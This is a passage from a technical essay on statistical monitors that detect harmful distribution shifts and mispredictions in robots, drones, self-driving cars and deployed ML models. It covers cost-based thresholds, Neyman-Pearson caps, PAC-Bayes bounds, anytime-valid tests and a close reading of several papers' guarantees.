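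Engineers rarely know the costs precisely, but a range may be enough to choose a classifier. Provost and Fawcett consider a task with five harmless cases for every harmful one, in which a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and the same classifier is best throughout that range. When they let the slope vary from 1/2 to 3, any of three classifiers could be best, so it would have been worth learning more about the costs.

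### Capping one error rate

Some engineers prefer not to put a price on a crash. They can instead use the Neyman-Pearson criterion from statistical hypothesis testing, which sets a maximum for one error rate and makes the other as low as possible. On the ROC plot, a maximum false alarm rate is a vertical line, and the best monitor has the highest curve where it meets that line. A maximum miss rate is a horizontal line, and the best monitor's curve meets it furthest to the left.

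Which error to cap depends on which is harder to tolerate. *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) gives the example of aerospace engineers, who would rather scrap a working circuit than put a broken one on a spacecraft. Scrapping a working circuit costs money, but a broken one could end the mission, so they would cap misses. A team that can review only a certain number of alarms a day would instead cap the total number of alarms. Provost and Fawcett treat this second problem as closely related to the Neyman-Pearson problem.

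The criterion is also useful when people cannot agree on the costs or express them in the same units. A delivery company and the people who live under its flight path may never agree on the price of an injury, but they might agree that the monitor should miss no more than 1% of dangerous approaches. People can also cap the two error rates without knowing the prevalence, which helps if the prevalence is likely to change.

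Someone still has to choose the cap. In hypothesis testing it is usually 0.05, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as a longstanding convention. The uncapped error can also become very large. To address this, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) lets a classifier leave some cases undecided so that both error rates can be low among the rest, but somebody then has to deal with the undecided cases.

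Both approaches rank inputs in the same order and differ only in where they place the threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score for a capped error rate is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an input is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. At a fixed prevalence, p rises with this ratio, so ranking inputs by either gives the same order.

A cap therefore implies a ratio of costs, whether or not anyone has calculated it. In the bell-curve example, capping misses at 5% sets the threshold where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, this threshold is best only if preventing a crash is worth 999 needless landings. If one in 100 is harmful, the same cap implies a ratio of 99. A company that keeps its cap while its drones move to safer routes, where fewer inputs are harmful, is acting as if preventing a crash were now worth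 more needless landings.

The total gain of 33 units also does not show that the monitor misses nearly a quarter of the harmful inputs, or who is harmed when it does. The expected-cost calculation treats one loss of 50,000 units as equal to a thousand losses of 50, although the first might bankrupt the company. The threshold of 1.96% looks precise but may rest on a guess about the cost of a crash. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) adds that minimising cost gives no explicit control over either error rate. If a threshold only just keeps an error rate within a cap on recorded cases, the rate has a fair chance of exceeding the cap in use. Some calibration methods leave a margin for this and give a statistical guarantee.

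It seems sensible for an engineer who starts from costs to calculate the resulting miss rate, and for one who starts from a cap on an error rate to calculate the implied cost of a crash. If either number is absurd, one of the inputs is probably wrong.

### Why unusualness is not enough

Neither approach can rescue a score that leaves out what determines the harm. Suppose the drone's monitor could observe two features of an object, whether it looks unfamiliar and whether it is near the flight path. These are invented counts for 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful:

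| Object | Inputs | Harmful | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, far away | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
| Unfamiliar, far away | 9,000 | 6 | 0.07% |
| Familiar, near | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Unfamiliar, near | 100 | 40 | 40% |

With the threshold at 1/51, the monitor should raise an alarm for both kinds of nearby object. It would catch 85 harmful inputs and raise 915 false alarms, for a gain of 85 × 50 − 915 = 3,335 units. A monitor that scores only unfamiliarity cannot single out nearby objects. It does best by never raising an alarm, because flagging all unfamiliar objects would catch 46 harmful inputs but raise 9,054 false alarms, for a loss of 6,754 units.

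Unfamiliarity is still informative. If a false alarm cost 10 units and B stayed at 50, the threshold would rise to one in six, and only unfamiliar nearby objects would justify an alarm. A monitor that measured only distance would then lose money by flagging every nearby object.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a similar result for classifiers that receive a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs. They compare the expected cost of accepting an input with that of rejecting it, and find that the classifier should reject when

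$$r(x) + D\,\frac{\pi_O}{1-\pi_O}\,g(x) > c$$

Here r(x) is the expected loss from the classifier's mistakes if x is a familiar input, and g(x) is how many times as probable x is among foreign inputs as among familiar ones. π_O is the share of inputs that are foreign, D is the loss averted by rejecting a foreign input, and c is the loss from rejecting a familiar one. A detector that uses only g(x) does not account for r(x).

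In a test on synthetic data, each method had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones. With g(x) alone, the classifier was wrong on 15.7% of the familiar inputs it accepted. Combining g(x) and r(x) reduced this to 13.3%, and r(x) alone could not meet both limits.

Estimating g(x) requires some knowledge of the foreign inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no method can learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone if it has to work for every possible distribution. Their method also uses unlabelled data recorded in use, which contain both familiar and foreign inputs. Many detectors use only the density of the training data and flag inputs where it is low. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show how this can fail even at finding foreign inputs. If the training data follow a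 bell curve and the foreign data cluster tightly around its centre, the foreign inputs have a higher average log density than the familiar ones. A sensor stuck near its average reading would produce foreign data like this.

Franc and colleagues' formula also gives every foreign input the same cost D, so a strange bird on the horizon would count as much as an equally improbable crane in the drone's path.

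## Detecting a harmful change from the results of several runs

Farid and colleagues count new conditions as OOD only if the robot's expected cost is higher than under the training conditions. They built a statistical test for this in 2021 and later extended it. After a few runs in the new conditions, their monitor outputs "OOD", "within distribution" or "unknown".

The test needs a cost between 0 and 1 that the robot can measure after each run. For a robot arm lifting an object, the cost can be 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The test needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, but it detects harm only after some has occurred. A monitor that flags a single prediction before the robot acts on it has to use predicted costs instead.

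### Bounding the cost under training conditions

The monitor first needs an estimate of how well the robot performs under training conditions. The average cost in the training environments is usually too optimistic, because training selects a policy (the learned rule that turns sensor readings into actions) to do well in those particular environments. Farid and colleagues correct for this with a PAC-Bayes bound.

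PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability and up to a margin. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over policies. Engineers choose the first, the prior P₀, before they see the training environments. Training then produces the second, the posterior P, which favours policies with low costs. The engineers draw one policy from P for the robot. If P is close to P₀, training has adapted the policy only slightly to its particular environments, so the training cost is a fairly good guide to the cost elsewhere. The margin must grow as P moves further from P₀.

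Suppose there are m training environments, drawn independently from one distribution, and the engineers accept an error probability of δ. The upper bound U on the policy's expected cost is

$$U=\bar c_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{R},\qquad R=\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\dfrac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}$$

Here c̄_train is the average training cost, and D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀. The expected cost exceeds U with probability at most δ over the random draw of the environments and the policy. Applying the same result to 1 minus the cost gives a lower bound, L = c̄_train − √R. The training procedure is designed to minimize U, so lowering the training cost doesn't help if it moves P too far from the prior.

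Most PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average cost of all the policies in P. To compare the cost in new conditions with such a bound, the robot would have to try many policies there. Farid and colleagues use a newer version that covers the single policy the robot runs.

The margin shrinks slowly as the number of environments grows. Even if P equals P₀, √R at δ = 0.01 is 0.14 for 500 environments and 0.03 for 10,000. (In the grasping experiment, Farid and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.1 from 500 mugs, which this formula cannot give. The tighter inequality from which they derive it could, so they presumably used that one.)

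### Three possible answers

The engineers fix a number of runs n and a second error allowance, δ′, before they look at any results. The monitor then works as follows:

1. Run the policy in n new environments and compute the average cost, c̄_new.
2. Compute a margin for chance, γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n).
3. Answer "OOD" if c̄_new − γ > U.
4. Answer "within distribution" if c̄_new + γ ≤ L.
5. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

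The engineers can choose different allowances for steps 3 and 4. The monitor can never return both of the first two answers, because the average cannot be above U and below L at once.

The guarantee for the OOD answer, Theorem 3 in the paper, concerns the difference between the true expected costs under new and training conditions:

$$\Pr\big[\,C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{train}}\ \ge\ \bar c_{\text{new}}-\gamma-U\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta-\delta'$$

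The proof adds the probabilities of two possible errors. U may be too low, which has probability at most δ, or the new runs may have gone worse than expected by more than γ by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its expected value, shows that the second error has probability at most δ′. The theorem makes the corresponding statement for "within distribution".

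Farid and colleagues also give a version based on p-values. If c̄_new is above U, then harmless conditions would produce such a high average with a probability of at most exp(−2n(c̄_new − U)²), provided that U is valid. The monitor answers "OOD" when this number is no higher than a chosen significance level, and it tests for "within distribution" in the same way. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two significance levels in its check for "unknown", so programmers should follow the proof in the appendix.)

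### What ten runs can show

Suppose that U is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and δ′ is 0.04, so the total allowance is 5%. The robot makes ten runs, each of which succeeds or fails. The margin γ is then 0.40, and the monitor answers "OOD" only if the average cost exceeds 0.50, which takes at least six failures. If the failure rate has tripled from 0.1 to 0.3, ten runs will include six or more failures only about 5% of the time.

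Much of this caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for any cost between 0 and 1 and is loose for rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.1, six failures in ten runs happen about once in 7,000 attempts, far less often than the 4% that δ′ allows. An exact binomial calculation would require only four failures. The table gives the probability of an OOD answer under different rules, always with U = 0.1:

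| Rule for ten runs | Failures needed | True failure rate 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, 5% allowance | 6 | 0.01% | 5% | 38% |
| p-value, 5% significance | 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 62% |
| Exact binomial, 4% allowance for chance | 4 | 1.3% | 35% | 83% |
| Confidence interval, 90% allowance | 2 | 26% | 85% | 99% |

The last row follows a suggestion by Farid and colleagues for when missing a harmful change is dangerous. It allows a false-positive rate of up to 90%, but the actual rate here is 26%, and the monitor detects the tripled failure rate 85% of the time. More runs also help. With the 5% allowance, the monitor detects a failure rate of 0.3 about two-thirds of the time after 50 runs and about 95% of the time after 100.

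Answering "within distribution" takes much more evidence. Even if L were as high as 0.1 and every run succeeded, γ would have to fall to 0.1, which takes at least 161 runs. L is lower than U in practice, and at L = 0.05 the number rises to 644. If the training cost is no larger than √R, L is zero or negative, and no number of successes is enough.

The difficulty comes partly from the definition of "within distribution", which includes conditions exactly as hard as the training conditions but excludes conditions that are very slightly harder. No practical number of runs is enough to tell these cases apart, so a robot in a building just like those it trained in will get the answer "unknown" most of the time.

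### What the two guaranteed error rates mean

In a remark after Theorem 3, Farid and colleagues state that the monitor's false positive and false negative rates are each at most δ + δ′, where δ and δ′ are the allowances for the corresponding test. They define a false negative as the answer "within distribution" under OOD conditions, so a monitor that always answered "unknown" would have a false negative rate of zero. In the ten-run example, the monitor answers "unknown" about 95% of the time when the failure rate has tripled, and its false negative rate is still below 5%.

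If an operator acts only when the monitor answers "OOD", an "unknown" answer under harmful conditions is a miss. The operator could instead use the fallback until the monitor answers "within distribution". The guarantee would then limit misses, but the robot might have to complete at least 161 runs without a failure before it could return to normal operation.

The theorem limits how often harmless conditions lead to an OOD answer. It does not support the remark's other claim, that when the monitor answers "OOD", the conditions are harmless with a probability of at most δ + δ′. The share of OOD answers that are wrong also depends on prevalence, as it did for the driving detector. If 1 in 100 moves to a new building is harmful, and a monitor answers "OOD" for half of the harmful moves and 5% of the harmless ones, 91% of its alarms are false. The real false-alarm rate may well be much lower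 than 5%, as the table suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The two allowances also behave differently over time. Engineers may train a policy once and test it in many buildings. Each test uses new runs, which may be unlucky, but if U is too low, it is too low in every test. A guarantee averaged over many possible training sets is of little use to a company that has only one, so anyone who reports an error rate should state what it averages over.

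### Bowls, obstacles and wind

Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm that chooses its grasp from an overhead depth image. They trained the policy in simulation on mugs placed within a 10-centimetre square. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, both versions of the monitor reported "OOD" after four grasps in simulation and three with a real arm. Three grasps are enough under the formula only if all three fail, so the monitor was quick mainly because the arm was bad at grasping bowls.

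Smaller changes were harder to detect. The researchers also spread the mugs over wider areas and made ten grasps with the real arm for each area. The arm failed more often as the area grew, but the monitor output "OOD" only when the mugs were spread over a 50-centimetre square.

In the other experiment, a drone chose among recorded manoeuvres to avoid randomly placed cylinders. The cost was zero if the drone stayed at least a set distance from every obstacle and rose towards 1 as the drone came closer. Farid and colleagues compared their cost-based monitor with two detectors that use only the network's output and flag cases where it does not clearly favour one manoeuvre. In simulation, they reduced the number of cylinders from nine to four, which left the expected cost almost unchanged. The two detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets of ten environments, while the cost-based monitor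 flagged 0.1%.

The comparison detectors flagged slightly harder courses more often than the cost-based monitor, which tended to return "unknown". This helps an operator who wants early warning, but these detectors also flagged courses easier than the training environments, so their alarms were weak evidence that the drone was in trouble.

The tests with a real drone show the benefit of monitoring costs more clearly. The researchers used a fan to create winds of up to about five metres per second. The depth image does not show wind, so a detector that relied on the network's output could not have detected it. The cost-based monitor's confidence rose with the wind speed, and it reported OOD when the wind was strongest. In another test, with narrower gaps between obstacles, ten flights were not enough for the monitor to report OOD.

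### Checking after every run

The finding that the monitor detected bowls after three grasps comes from a graph that updates the evidence after every grasp, but the guarantee applies only to a number of runs fixed in advance. If an operator checks after every run and stops at the first alarm, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Farid and colleagues leave this kind of monitoring to future work.

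Twenty separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If each test reuses the earlier data, the results overlap and the chance grows more slowly, but with enough tests a false alarm is still practically certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated sequences of up to 1,000 zeros and ones. They computed a standard lower bound on the average, with an allowed error rate of 10%. The bound stayed within that rate when they checked each sequence once, but when they updated it as the data came in, it had soon been wrong at some point in more than 10% of the sequences.

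One remedy is to divide the error allowance among the checks, for example by giving the i-th check a share of 6/(π²i²), so that the shares of an endless series of checks add up to 1. This division is valid but wasteful. With a total allowance of 5%, the hundredth check gets about three in a million, so it needs very strong evidence even though it uses almost the same data as the ninety-ninth.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this by treating the evidence as a gambler's wealth. Suppose the robot's failure rate is at most 0.1 when nothing is wrong. A gambler who suspects otherwise starts with 1 unit of money, multiplies it by 3 after each failure, and multiplies it by 7/9 after each success. At a failure rate of 0.1, the expected multiplier is

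$$0.1\times 3 + 0.9\times \tfrac{7}{9} = 1$$

so the bet is fair, and at any lower failure rate the gambler loses money on average. Ville's inequality says that someone who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair or unfavourable bets, without going into debt, has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For α = 0.04, the monitor can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches 25, no matter how often the operator checks it.

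Failures in all of the first three runs raise the alarm, because they bring the gambler's wealth to 27. Four failures in the first eight runs also raise it. If the true failure rate is 0.3, the gambler tends to gain, and the alarm comes after 21 to 28 runs on average. Different multipliers would detect other failure rates faster, but the false-alarm guarantee holds for any multipliers that make the bet fair or unfavourable under harmless conditions.

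### Tracking a deployed model with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply anytime-valid methods to models that are already in use. Their procedure needs a loss with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, but no special training. The engineers first use labelled data from the original conditions to compute an upper bound U on the model's expected loss, or risk. As labels for new cases arrive, the monitor updates a lower bound Lₜ on the average risk so far. The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that with high probability all of them are correct at once. The monitor raises an alarm when

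$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the increase in risk that the operator is willing to tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error allowances for the two bounds. The comparison is much like the OOD test for robots, except that it stays valid under continuous checking and ignores increases too small to matter.

In one test, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received altered ones, with ε set to 10 percentage points of error. Shifting the digits within the image was the only alteration that consistently caused an alarm, although to a human it looks like the mildest. In the TASTE experiments described earlier, moving a digit within a larger frame did not reduce a different network's accuracy. The same shift can therefore be harmless to one model and harmful to another, and a detector that uses only the images cannot distinguish the two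 cases.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated a test that uses scores based on the model's errors to check whether the order of the data matters. The test responded similarly to a slow drift that did little harm and to one that did a lot. It did not detect a harmful change that was present from the first case, because it had no earlier data for comparison.

Their own method also allows conditions to keep changing, but in that case it tracks the average risk since the start, which can hide a late change. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for its first 1,000 cases and 20% after that, and ε is 5 percentage points. The average error rate passes 10% only after another 500 cases, and the monitor needs still more cases to establish this with statistical confidence.

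One solution is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms will eventually occur, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. An operator who wants an average of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms would set δ to 1 in 10,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection scheme to harmful shifts and shows that the more a change raises the model's loss, the shorter the expected delay in detecting it.

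### Doing without labels

Labels may come too late to be useful. A bank, for example, may learn only years later whether a borrower repays. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of cases that the first one handles badly.

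The method uses labelled data to find a threshold on the predicted error that separates large true errors from small ones. While the model is in use, the monitor tracks the share of cases whose predicted error is above this threshold. It raises an alarm when this share rises clearly above the share of large errors in the labelled data, allowing for a tolerance and correcting for continuous checking.

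The researchers tested the threshold on data about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most of the training data for certain groups, such as cases with a high value of one feature, so that the first model would do badly on them, and then gradually brought these groups back. The second model predicted the size of the first model's errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variance. Its threshold still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. Usually, at least three-quarters of the cases it flagged had large errors, though that share fell to 60% in the worst results.

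The false-alarm guarantee assumes that, on average over the cases so far, the share of cases that the threshold flags despite their small errors is no higher than under the original conditions. Amoukou and colleagues say that this need not hold exactly and report only small violations in realistic settings. However, an operator without labels cannot check this assumption. For example, if a city builds many odd-looking houses that the first model prices correctly, the second model might flag them all and cause a false alarm.

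Missed changes may be the larger problem. In a recession, applicants who look like last year's may default twice as often. The inputs have not changed, so the second model predicts the same errors as before. A monitor that uses only the inputs cannot detect this change, so an operator would need at least some labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether a model's average risk has risen too far above its original level. The title refers to prediction-powered inference, a technique that uses a small labelled sample to correct a model's predictions about a larger unlabelled one.

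### Monitoring a safety certificate during a run

A robot produces evidence at every step of a run, so an anytime-valid test can also work within a single run. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use one to check a robot's safety argument. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state of the robot a nonnegative number, which is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the probability that a robot starting at state x₀ ever reaches an unsafe state is at most B(x₀). When engineers learn B from data, the condition on its expected value may be false or become false when the surroundings change.

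The monitor bets that B will rise. After each step, it multiplies its wealth by

$$1+\lambda_t\,\big(B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)\big)$$

and it raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the certificate is valid, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm in each run to α. The monitor sets the stake λₜ from past changes in B, bets nothing when B has recently been falling, and keeps the stake small enough that the wealth cannot become negative.

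Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with α at 5%. For a valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. When they added a disturbance that made another certificate invalid, 82% of the starting states had an alarm rate above 5%. A simpler monitor that raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value had an alarm rate above 5% for only 18% of the starting states.

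A robot can still be safe when its certificate is invalid. In the disturbed system, a more cautious setting of the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system stayed in its safe region in all of them. If the harmful event is reaching an unsafe state, all of these alarms were false. Cao and colleagues state that the monitor tests the certificate and does not predict accidents.

They also tried the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant force on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. Of 180 faulty runs, 83 were unsafe without intervention and 19 were unsafe when alarms were used to stop the arm. The arm completed its task in 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it.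 The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults.

For this test, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm probability for a whole run to about 27%, even though α was 10%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 of the faulty runs. Many of the exits the monitor missed happened within 35 to 39 steps, before it had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

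## Flagging a harmful misprediction through the planner's costs

A self-driving car that mispredicts another car's turn may have only a second or two to react, which is too little time to gather evidence over dozens of steps. The monitor that Farid and colleagues built for self-driving cars in 2022 can raise an alarm after a single step, because it compares the observed cost with many predicted costs from the planner.

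### Ranking the observed cost

The planner in their study picks the path with the lowest weighted sum of seven costs. These penalise a short time to collision, closeness to other road users, distance from the goal, distance from the reference route, speeding, discomfort and reversing. A neural network called Trajectron++ predicts how the other road users will move, in the form of a probability distribution over their future paths. In each planning cycle, the monitor does the following:

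1. Draw M possible futures for each road user from the network's distribution.
2. Compute the planner's cost in every one of these futures, for each time step ahead.
3. When a time step arrives, compute the cost again from the positions that the car now observes.
4. Raise an alarm, and name the road user responsible, if at most n of the M predicted costs are higher than the observed cost.

The planner needs the first two steps anyway, so the monitor adds less than 0.1 milliseconds of computation.

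The monitor does not flag a turn away from the car's lane, because that lowers the observed cost. It also tends not to flag a dangerous turn that the network predicted, because many of the predicted costs are then high too. Since the monitor detects unexpected increases in cost rather than danger itself, a car heading for a collision that the network predicted needs some other safeguard.

Let q be the probability, under the network's distribution, that a predicted cost is higher than the observed one. Farid and colleagues call a time step a *p-quantile anomaly* if q ≤ p. With p = 5%, this means the observed cost is among the worst 5% of the network's distribution. The distribution of costs has no formula, so the monitor has to estimate q from its M samples.

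### Two bounds that add up to one

The number of predicted costs above the observed one follows a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability q. The monitor raises an alarm when this number is at most n, which becomes less likely as q grows. In a harmless step q is greater than p, so a false alarm is less likely than an alarm would be at q = p. In a harmful step q is at most p, so a miss is at most as likely as it would be at q = p. This gives the theorem's two bounds:

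$$\text{FPR}\le\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i},\qquad \text{FNR}\le\sum_{i=n+1}^{M}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}$$

The two sums together contain every term of the binomial distribution, so they add up to 1. With M = 60 and p = 5%, an engineer who chooses n = 0 gets bounds of 4.6% on false alarms and 95.4% on misses. Choosing n = 6 gives bounds of 97.0% on false alarms and 3.0% on misses.

Farid and colleagues are only partly right that this is a limitation of their analysis and not of the detector. Suppose one step has q = 5%, which counts as harmful, and another has q = 5.0001%, which counts as harmless. The samples from the two steps have practically the same distribution, so any rule that uses only the samples raises an alarm with practically the same probability on both. If that probability is 30%, the rule has a 70% chance of missing the harmful step and a 30% chance of a false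 alarm on the harmless one. Neither a better proof nor a larger M can help as long as the guarantee has to hold for every step on either side of the boundary.

The average error rates can still be low if few steps lie near the boundary. Suppose the network's predictions are perfect, so that the observed cost is just one more draw from the distribution of predicted costs. All M + 1 ranks are then equally likely, and the chance of an alarm is (n + 1)/(M + 1). Averaging over all values of q gives the last two columns of this table, for M = 60 and p = 5%:

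| n | False alarms, bound | Misses, bound | False alarms, average | Misses, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 95.4% | 0.1% | 69% |
| 3 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 0.5% |

With n = 6, both averages are small even though one of the bounds is almost useless. But these averages, unlike the theorem, depend on an assumption about how often each value of q occurs.

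### Leaving a margin

Engineers who verify software by simulation have the same problem. They run a randomised system many times, count how often it meets a requirement, and test whether the true probability is above a threshold. The car's monitor uses the same test. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that such a test cannot keep both error probabilities low around a single threshold. The usual remedy is an *indifference region*, a range of probabilities around the threshold in which the engineer accepts either answer. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) extends the idea to requirements that involve several probabilities.

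For the car, one could count a step as harmful if q is at most 1% and as harmless if q is at least 10%. With M = 100 and n = 4, the monitor then misses at most 0.3% of the harmful steps and raises a false alarm on at most 2.4% of the harmless ones. If a single threshold of p = 5% separates harmful from harmless steps instead, the same M and n give bounds of 56% for misses and 44% for false alarms.

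The number of samples needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks. To tell 4% from 6% with both error rates below 5%, the monitor would need about 1,300 samples for each road user, and halving the gap would roughly quadruple that number. Cases inside the margin have no guarantee. If the network is perfect, 9% of all steps have a q between 1% and 10%. The engineer has to accept either answer for those steps, which is reasonable only if they are borderline for the car.

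The guarantee also covers only one road user at one time step, while the monitor checks every road user at every step and raises an alarm at the first anomaly. False alarms therefore add up over a drive, as they do over a software agent's session. Farid and colleagues suggest requiring several anomalies before an alarm but leave this for later work.

They also interpret the theorem as a statement about precision, meaning that a step that raises an alarm is an anomaly with probability at least 1 minus the false-alarm bound. As with their earlier test for distribution shifts, this does not follow. If q were 6% at every step of a journey, every alarm would be false, however low the bound.

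### The driving tests

To test the monitor, Farid and colleagues simulated 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of driving data in which other cars can react to the self-driving one. They divided the scenarios into the 2,568 short stretches described earlier and labelled them by looking at plots of the true and predicted paths. The labels did not use the planner's costs, so they did not favour the monitor by construction. At 3.5% prevalence, the results imply the following precisions:

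| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among predicted costs | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Partial cost-degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% | 16% |
| Uniform cost-degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 23% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15% |
| Worst-case collision check | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Likelihood of the movement | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

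The two cost-degradation tests also check for costs higher than predicted, and their AUROC is close to the new monitor's. The worst-case check raises an alarm if the other driver could cause a collision by trying to. The likelihood detector, which doesn't use the car's plan, does far worse than all the others, so most of the gain seems to come from considering the consequences at all, and only a little from the particular way of ranking costs.

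The partial cost-degradation test has a lower miss rate than the new monitor. On these data it would catch about two more harmful stretches but raise about 250 more false alarms. By the expected-cost rule, this is worthwhile only if catching one harmful stretch is worth more than avoiding about 130 false alarms. The comparison somewhat overstates every detector's performance, because Farid and colleagues chose each one's best threshold on the same data they used to report its error rates.

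They also used the detectors to search recordings of human driving for scenes worth studying or retraining on. A human driver's costs are unknown, so the researchers used the sum of two of the planner's cost terms instead, time to collision and distance to other road users. The recordings contained 3,890 stretches and no collisions. The likelihood detector flagged 58.5% of the stretches, while the new monitor flagged 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on its threshold. In one scene that the monitor flagged, the network predicted that a pedestrian at a crossing would stand still, but the pedestrian walked quickly towards the car.

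A short list saves reviewers time, but a detector that flagged stretches at random could produce one just as short. These recordings had no labels, so the evidence that the flagged stretches were well chosen is the researchers' own impression of the scenes.

### Why a 5% bound gave 13.9% misses

The theorem lets an engineer choose M and n without any driving data, and Farid and colleagues also tested this, with p set to the conventional 5%. When they chose the rank to keep the false positive rate below 5%, that rate was 3.4% and the false negative rate was 28.8%. When they chose it to keep the false negative rate below 5%, the false positive rate was 4.2%, but the monitor missed 13.9% of the harmful stretches, nearly three times the bound.

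The 13.9% does not contradict the theorem, which limits how often the monitor misses a p-quantile anomaly. The 13.9% is the share of stretches that a person had labelled harmful and the monitor did not flag. A person looking at the plots may see that a car has cut in dangerously, even though 12% of the network's predicted futures were worse. Such a step is harmless by the theorem's definition, so failing to flag it counts as a miss only against the person's label.

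Farid and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to this mismatch and partly to the rarity of harmful stretches. Rarity by itself does not raise a false negative rate, but it makes the estimate less certain. With about 90 harmful stretches, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 23%, or wider if stretches from the same scenario resemble one another. The gap between 5% and 13.9% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone.

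The best threshold in the driving test corresponded to a p of about 35%. If the network's cost distribution had been accurate, the observed cost would have fallen in its top 35% in about 35% of checks, and the monitor would have flagged at least that share of stretches. It flagged only 8.4% of the harmless ones. The predicted costs were probably too high on most stretches, perhaps because the network predicted many dangerous movements that people rarely make. p is therefore a setting that engineers tune on labelled examples, and they can't read it as the probability of an unlucky outcome.

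Farid and colleagues note that a small set of labelled stretches is enough for this tuning. The single monitor with a tuned threshold also had lower false positive and false negative rates than their other attempt to reduce misses, which raised an alarm whenever any of four detectors did. That combination had a false positive rate of 15.2% and a false negative rate of 8.7%.

### When the predictor itself is off

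A threshold tuned on one set of roads may fail on another, because the predicted costs depend on the prediction network. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) applied the p-quantile test to 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, and it flagged all of them. They suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from the real ones in the network's training data that the predicted rewards no longer matched the outcomes. The number of checks may also have contributed, since forty independent checks per drive, each with a 5% chance of an alarm, would flag 87% of drives even if the network were perfect.

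Nakamura and colleagues instead measure regret, the gap between the best action and the one the car took. They calculate it after the drive from what the other drivers actually did, so the network's predictions play no part. Rewards are hard to compare across situations, though. In one simulated case the car expected a stopped truck to move off, changed lanes and collided, for a regret of 11.4. In another it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at a junction, for a regret of 11.7. To put such cases on a common scale, the researchers use the planner's probabilities of actions instead of their rewards:

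$$\text{regret}=\max_{a}P(a\mid\text{what the others did})-P(\hat a\mid\text{what the others did})$$

Here â is the action the car took, and an action's probability rises exponentially with its reward. On this scale, the collision scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. The method also works for planners without an explicit reward, such as a network that imitates recorded movements.

Calculating regret requires knowing what other road users did, so it can be used to sort recordings but not to stop a car in time. Sorting seems useful, since retraining the prediction network on the 20 drives with the highest regret cut collision costs by 65% in difficult test drives, compared with 33% after retraining on 20 random drives. However, there were only three difficult test drives. An engineer still has to choose how many drives count as failures. Nakamura and colleagues chose the top fifth, which would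 have included harmless drives if fewer than a fifth had gone wrong.

### Errors in what the car sees

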